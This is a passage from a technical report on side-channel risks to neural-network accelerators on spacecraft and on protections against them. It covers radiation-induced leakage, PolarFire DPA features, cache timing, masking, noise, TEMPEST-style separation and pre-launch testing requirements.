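Over months or years, radiation also leaves trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, so some transistors no longer switch off fully. *Physics-Based Modeling of TID Induced Global Static Leakage in Different CMOS Circuits* (2017) presents data from an FPGA whose idle supply current rose by several orders of magnitude during irradiation. The extra current can reveal a secret only if it depends on the data, because correlation ignores a constant increase.

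*Enhancing side-channel attacks through X-ray-induced leakage amplification* (2024) shows that an attacker with an X-ray source can increase a chip's side-channel leakage. The researchers aimed X-rays at selected parts of cryptographic circuits. The damage made the current there depend more strongly on the data and improved the signal-to-noise ratio. In orbit, radiation reaches the whole chip, so it may increase the noise from other circuits along with the signal. The experiment therefore does not show that a satellite's chips leak more as they age.

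*Influence of ionizing radiation on the conducted electromagnetic emission of integrated circuits* (2021) studied how radiation affects the electrical interference a chip emits through its wiring. Its purpose was to combine interference and radiation-tolerance tests, not to recover secrets. If years in orbit change a chip's emissions, templates that an attacker made from a new copy on the ground may no longer match them. The attacker could try irradiating the copy to a similar dose, but no published experiment appears to have tested this on a chip running a neural network.

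## Side-channel protection in space-grade chips and spacecraft requirements

Some space-grade chips have protection against side-channel attacks as well as radiation. Their makers designed the side-channel protection for encryption, so it covers only part of what happens when a satellite runs a neural network.

### What the PolarFire chips protect

Microchip sells its PolarFire FPGAs in commercial and radiation-tolerant versions. Its *Radiation-Tolerant PolarFire FPGA Product Overview* (2024) rates the radiation-tolerant version to a dose of 100 kilorads. The chip has 481,000 logic elements and 1,480 multipliers, enough for a sizeable neural network accelerator.

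Its side-channel protection targets differential power analysis (DPA), a family of statistical attacks on power traces that includes correlation power analysis. Microchip licenses the countermeasures from the security company Rambus and, according to Microchip's *Secure Hardware*, has built them into FPGAs since 2013. Rambus' *Licensed Countermeasures* lists several, such as balancing a chip's power draw, adding noise, and masking data and keys.

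Microchip applies these methods to two jobs. One circuit decrypts the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA. Another encrypts and decrypts the customer's own data, but only models with an S in the part number have it:

| Feature | Standard radiation-tolerant models | S models |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bitstreams with DPA protection | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors for tampering with voltage, temperature or clock | Yes | Yes |
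| DPA-resistant processor for the customer's encryption | No | Yes |
| Licence to use Rambus's methods in the customer's own circuits | No | Yes |
| Encrypted storage on the chip | No | Yes |

Microchip divides its commercial chips in the same way, so the radiation-tolerant S models lose none of these protections compared with the commercial S models.

Microchip, which makes the chips, claims in *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features* that all their built-in cryptographic algorithms resist DPA. Its *The Rising Threat and the PolarFire FPGA Crypto Processor* adds that an independent laboratory has certified many of the algorithms, but the certification covers whether they give correct answers, not how much they leak. A buyer would also want to know how many traces the protection has withstood, and against what equipment.

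Protecting the bitstream matters for neural networks because a designer can build the weights into it. An attacker who recovers the bitstream key gets every weight exactly, without attacking the network. The key would also be the easier target on an unprotected chip. In noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, recovering an AES key took far fewer traces than accurately copying even a small classifier.

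PolarFire chips also keep their configuration when the power is off, so they decrypt a bitstream only when someone loads or updates a design. Many other FPGAs reload their configuration from external memory each time they power on, and each reload lets an attacker record another trace.

Radiation limits the use of some security features in flight. The system controller, which Microchip's *Bitstream Security* describes as managing keys and all programming, has no protection against bit flips, so a particle strike could make it erase the chip. According to Microchip's *RT PolarFire Device Family Enhancements Compared to PolarFire Devices Application Note* (2026), the design software therefore holds the controller in reset after power-up by default. On the older RTPF500T, services that depend on the controller are then unavailable. The newer RTPF500ZT can release it from reset temporarily, for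 example to fetch a key, but Microchip recommends keeping that time short.

The older chip also uses the same silicon as a commercial PolarFire, so an attacker could study its leakage on a part anyone can buy. Microchip changed the silicon for the RTPF500ZT, mainly to improve its radiation tolerance and in-flight programming, so templates made on a commercial chip might fit the RTPF500ZT less well.

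### Encrypted weights and unprotected inference

An accelerator can't normally multiply by an encrypted weight, so the DPA-resistant processor on an S model decrypts the weights when the network starts and passes them to the accelerator. If the operator stores a weight of 3 as 181, an attacker who reads the memory learns only the 181, but the accelerator receives the 3. With an input of 5, its running total rises by 15, just as it would on a chip without encryption.

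Many of the weight-recovery attacks target these running totals, which each PolarFire multiplier stores in a 48-bit accumulator. Microchip's table of security features lists no side-channel protection for the multipliers. The company's *Defending Against Side-Channel Attacks With PolarFire FPGAs* includes "proprietary algorithms" among the secrets that side-channel attackers can infer, but the countermeasures it describes protect cryptographic functions. Microchip also warns that most cryptography built from FPGA logic isn't inherently resistant to these attacks. There is no obvious reason why a neural network built from the same logic would be safer.

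The Rambus licence gives the customer legal permission to use the patented methods, but the customer still has to design a protected accelerator. Microchip describes the licence as covering cryptographic designs, so an operator should check whether it extends to neural networks.

The total power draw of a PolarFire accelerator might not reveal single weights when many multipliers work at once on the same input, as the FPGA study of parallel multiplication units found. But this protection comes from the accelerator's layout and would be the same on a chip with no security features.

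Encrypted storage on the chip is also small. The RTPF500ZT has 221 pages that each hold 204 bytes of encrypted data, or about 45 kilobytes in all. EfficientNet-B0, the network attacked in *BarraCUDA*, has 5.3 million parameters and would need almost 120 times as much space at one byte per parameter. A designer would more likely use the storage for a key and keep the encrypted weights elsewhere.

Microchip (2025) also announced a radiation-tolerant chip that combines a PolarFire FPGA with five RISC-V processor cores. The processor and FPGA share one power domain, so a voltage sensor built from the FPGA's logic might detect a neural network running on the processor. This would matter mainly on a satellite that lets customers load their own circuits.

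A processor that shuffles its instructions could protect inference as well as encryption. *ShuffleV* (2025) describes tests in which a RISC-V processor of this kind ran both AES and a neural network on a commercial FPGA, using unmodified software. Engineers could in principle build a similar processor in a space-grade FPGA. It would suit small networks, because it would work through instructions in sequence and be much slower than an accelerator with hundreds of multipliers.

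### Protection against software attacks on NOEL-V

Frontgrade Gaisler's NOEL-V is a RISC-V processor for spacecraft. Its main security features address software exploits rather than side-channel attacks. An attacker who finds a bug in a program may overwrite part of its memory and make it jump to the wrong instructions. The company's *NOEL-V Processors Security Extensions for Safe and Secure Computing* describes two defences against this. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of each function's return address, so the processor can detect a change to the first. Landing pads mark the places where a program may jump.

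These features help stop an attacker who takes over a program from copying a model's weights straight from memory. They don't make multiplications take equal time or change how the chip's current depends on its data, so they would not hinder an attacker with a probe.

Frontgrade Gaisler's *NOEL-V* also describes a hypervisor mode, which lets separate applications run on one processor as if each had its own. This separation stops one application from reading another's memory directly, but the applications may still affect each other's timing through shared hardware, particularly the cache.

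### Cache timing on flight processors

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading data takes much longer if they are not in the cache. Each address can usually go in only a few places in the cache, so an attacker's program can fill those places with its own data, let the victim run, and then time each read of that data. If one read is slow, the victim must have used an address that shares the same place.

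For most neural networks, a cache side channel would reveal more about the architecture than the weights. A network usually reads all of a layer's weights in the same order, whatever their values, but a larger layer occupies more of the cache for longer. A network that skips zero weights would be an exception, because its pattern of reads would reveal which weights are zero.

Randomised caches scramble the link between addresses and cache locations, so an attacker doesn't know which data share a location. *Randomized Caches in Hardware* (2026) examined four designs. Three, CEASER-S, ScatterCache and MIRAGE, reduced instructions per clock cycle by similar amounts. The fourth, SassCache, also divides the cache between programs, which leaves each with less space.

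Researchers have tried related ideas on the LEON processors used in spacecraft. In a student project at Imperial College London, *Customizable Security-Aware Cache for FPGA-based Soft Processors*, Kurek (2010) built a cache for the LEON3 designed to resist timing attacks by changing where data go. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ESA-EFL* was a project to assess a time-randomised cache in NGMP, the multicore LEON design that led to the GR740.

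Engineers also randomise caches for safety. If a program's timing varies randomly, they can use statistics to estimate how often it will miss a deadline. Trilla, Hernandez and colleagues analysed this purpose together with security in *Cache Side-Channel Attacks and Time-Predictability in High-Performance Critical Real-Time Systems*. Deadline estimates need the cache layout to vary from run to run, but it doesn't matter if another program discovers the layout. Security requires the layout to stay secret, so a cache designed for predictable timing won't necessarily stop an attack.

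Designers have simpler options on existing chips. SPARTA's entry on timing countermeasures suggests dividing the cache between programs, locking part of it or switching it off for sensitive operations. Emptying the cache is not enough by itself, according to the entry. On Microchip's planned RISC-V chip, designers could set aside part of the 2-megabyte shared cache as ordinary memory with predictable access times and run a small network from it.

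None of these measures would have stopped the attack by Maji and colleagues, which relied on how long arithmetic took. The remedy is constant-time code. According to the same SPARTA entry, a compiler can reintroduce variable timing into code that looks constant-time, so engineers need to inspect the compiled program and time it on the actual processor.

### What noise and masking would achieve

Power randomisation adds random activity to a chip to make the data-dependent part of its power draw harder to see. According to the entry on this method in SPARTA (2022), which the Aerospace Corporation revised in August 2026, the underlying leakage remains. An attacker may still succeed by averaging more traces or by profiling the chip first.

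The benefit of a noise generator can be limited, because the number of traces a correlation attack needs grows in proportion to the variance of the noise. If a generator adds noise with twice the standard deviation of the existing noise, the total variance becomes 1² + 2² = 5 times as large. An attack on the Jetson Orin Nano that needed 300,000 traces would then need 1.5 million, which the setup in *BarraCUDA* could have recorded in about half a day. To make the attack need 100 times as many traces, the generator's noise would need about ten times the standard deviation of the existing noise, and producing it takes power.

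Noise is more useful for protecting an image or a prompt that passes through the chip only once, because the attacker can't average the noise away over repeated runs.

SPARTA also includes masking, which The Aerospace Corporation estimates nearly doubles the number of operations. Maji's masked chip used 5.5 times as much energy per step, which is a safer starting point for a power budget. According to the catalogue, one unmasked value anywhere in the computation can undo the protection. Its masking guidance deals mainly with encryption keys, so a team protecting a neural network would have to work out which weights, activations and running totals need masking.

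A tamper-resistant enclosure costs more to build but, as The Aerospace Corporation points out, uses less power than the alternatives. It would help most during ground testing.

### Separating sensitive signals on a spacecraft

The Aerospace Corporation's sample requirements, which a programme can adapt for its own contracts, apply TEMPEST rules to satellites. They cover leakage between payloads, and between a payload and the bus, the part of the satellite that supplies its power, communications and control. They cite a US Defense Department directive, DODD S-5200.19, and PE-19, a control on electromagnetic leakage in the US government's general security catalogue.

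The requirements call for separating sensitive "red" wiring from "black" wiring, as the L3Harris interface box does. A programme must give figures for the distance between cables, the signal reduction from filters on the red power lines, and the allowed grounding resistance. It must also specify insulating separators for metal parts that could accidentally carry a signal out of the protected area, such as a pipe or bracket passing through its wall.

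Shielding has to cover the data links between boxes as well as the chips. Every connector and cable opening can let signals through, so a well-shielded processor may still leak through its wiring. Encrypting the data on those links hides it from other equipment on the satellite, but an observer can still see when messages pass and perhaps how long they are.

Filters on a power line have a similar limit. They can remove the fast variations that reveal single operations, but they have to let the average power through, so measurements from a neighbouring payload might still show when a processor is busy. A battery or a dummy load could smooth out these slower changes, but either would add mass or waste power.

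For a satellite with hosted payloads, the sample requirements include a pre-launch evaluation with the payloads in their planned arrangement. Testing each box alone could miss leakage through a shared cable or power supply. The requirements are guidance until a customer or regulator makes them binding, so a commercial operator with a confidential neural network would probably have to write them into its own contracts.

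### What to specify and test before launch

A programme that makes its own chip has to include power randomisation before it sends the design for manufacture. A programme that buys a chip must choose one that already has the protection it needs, and obtain evidence for that exact model, configuration and manufacturing revision. SPARTA advises programmes to:

- set a required level of resistance for each type of chip, against both simple power analysis and DPA
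- define what equipment and access the attacker may have, and how many traces they can record
- test hardware that represents the production version, without relying on the designer's assurances
- measure how strongly the remaining leakage depends on the secret, not just how much noise the protection adds
- record the effects on power, size, weight and cost.

The trace limit in a requirement needs particular care for neural networks. A satellite that processes an image every ten seconds runs its network 8,640 times a day, or about 16 million times in five years. An implant that recorded every run would have 300,000 traces after 35 days. On a ground copy, the *BarraCUDA* equipment could collect the same number in under three hours. A requirement based only on access in orbit would therefore set the limit far too low to protect against people who handle test units. To protect a secret image,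 the limit might be a single trace, but the test should assume that the attacker has already profiled an identical chip.

After launch, nobody can normally add a noise circuit, move a cable or replace a processor, but software updates can still add constant-time code or shuffling. Operators can also load a new circuit onto an FPGA. The RTPF500ZT supports several ways of doing this in flight, so an operator could replace an unmasked accelerator with a masked one. However, the masked version might need several times as much logic, and the designers would need to reserve that space before launch.

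Updates can also weaken protection that passed ground tests. SPARTA calls for further testing when an update changes the protected computation, the compiler, memory use, or the power or clock settings. For a neural network, uploading new weights of the same size would probably require less testing than uploading a new architecture, which changes the order and timing of the operations. The team would need to keep a representative copy of the hardware on the ground for these tests and protect it from attackers.

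### The European Space Agency's laboratory

The European Space Agency (ESA) now has its own equipment for tests of this kind. *New ESA Hardware Security Laboratory built by eShard* (Delestre, 2025) describes a facility at ESTEC, the agency's technical centre in the Netherlands. The security company eShard won the contract in a competition that opened in 2024. It surveyed current attacks, chose and checked the equipment, then installed it and trained ESA's engineers.

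The laboratory can record side-channel traces and deliberately disturb a chip with electromagnetic pulses or brief changes to its voltage or clock. Engineers control the instruments from any authorised computer on ESA's secure network, so the traces stay inside the agency. eShard also supplied ready-made attack scenarios and reference data.

The main concern behind the project is ground equipment, such as user terminals and antennas, which people can reach. Delestre cites the engineer Lennert Wouters, who took control of a Starlink user terminal in 2022 with a home-made device that cost about €230. Wouters disrupted the chip's operation to get past its security, so this was an active attack rather than a passive measurement. But it targeted real equipment from a working satellite network, which none of the neural network experiments has done.

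ESA may use eShard's work when it checks equipment for IRIS², the European Union's planned network of secure communications satellites. The announcement does not mention neural networks or test results. The same instruments could measure an onboard AI accelerator, since the attacks on development boards used similar probes and oscilloscopes.

### Which measures suit which attacks

The following matches are judgements based on how each attack works, not test results:

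| Attack | Measure most likely to stop it | Measure that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the key to an encrypted bitstream | DPA-protected loading | Masking the network |
| Timing a microcontroller's arithmetic | Constant-time code | Randomised cache |
| Recovering weights by correlation at a test bench | Masking the weights and activations | Encrypted storage |
| Reading the architecture with a probe | Enclosure that resists opening | Masking |
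| Measuring from another circuit on the same FPGA | Keeping untrusted circuits off the chip | Shielding around the chip |
| Picking up emissions from a metre away | Shielding | Bitstream encryption |
| Recovering an image or word from one trace | Masking the inputs and activations | Masking only the weights |

A network's architecture is difficult to protect electronically because an attacker can still see how long each layer takes, even when masking hides every value in the computation. A designer could make all the layers take the same time, but if three layers take 2, 5 and 1 milliseconds, extending each to 5 would raise the total from 8 to 15 milliseconds. The chip would also have to do dummy work that draws similar power during the extra time, or the drop in power would show where each layer ended. The extra energy would be hard to justify for a network with a standard, published architecture.
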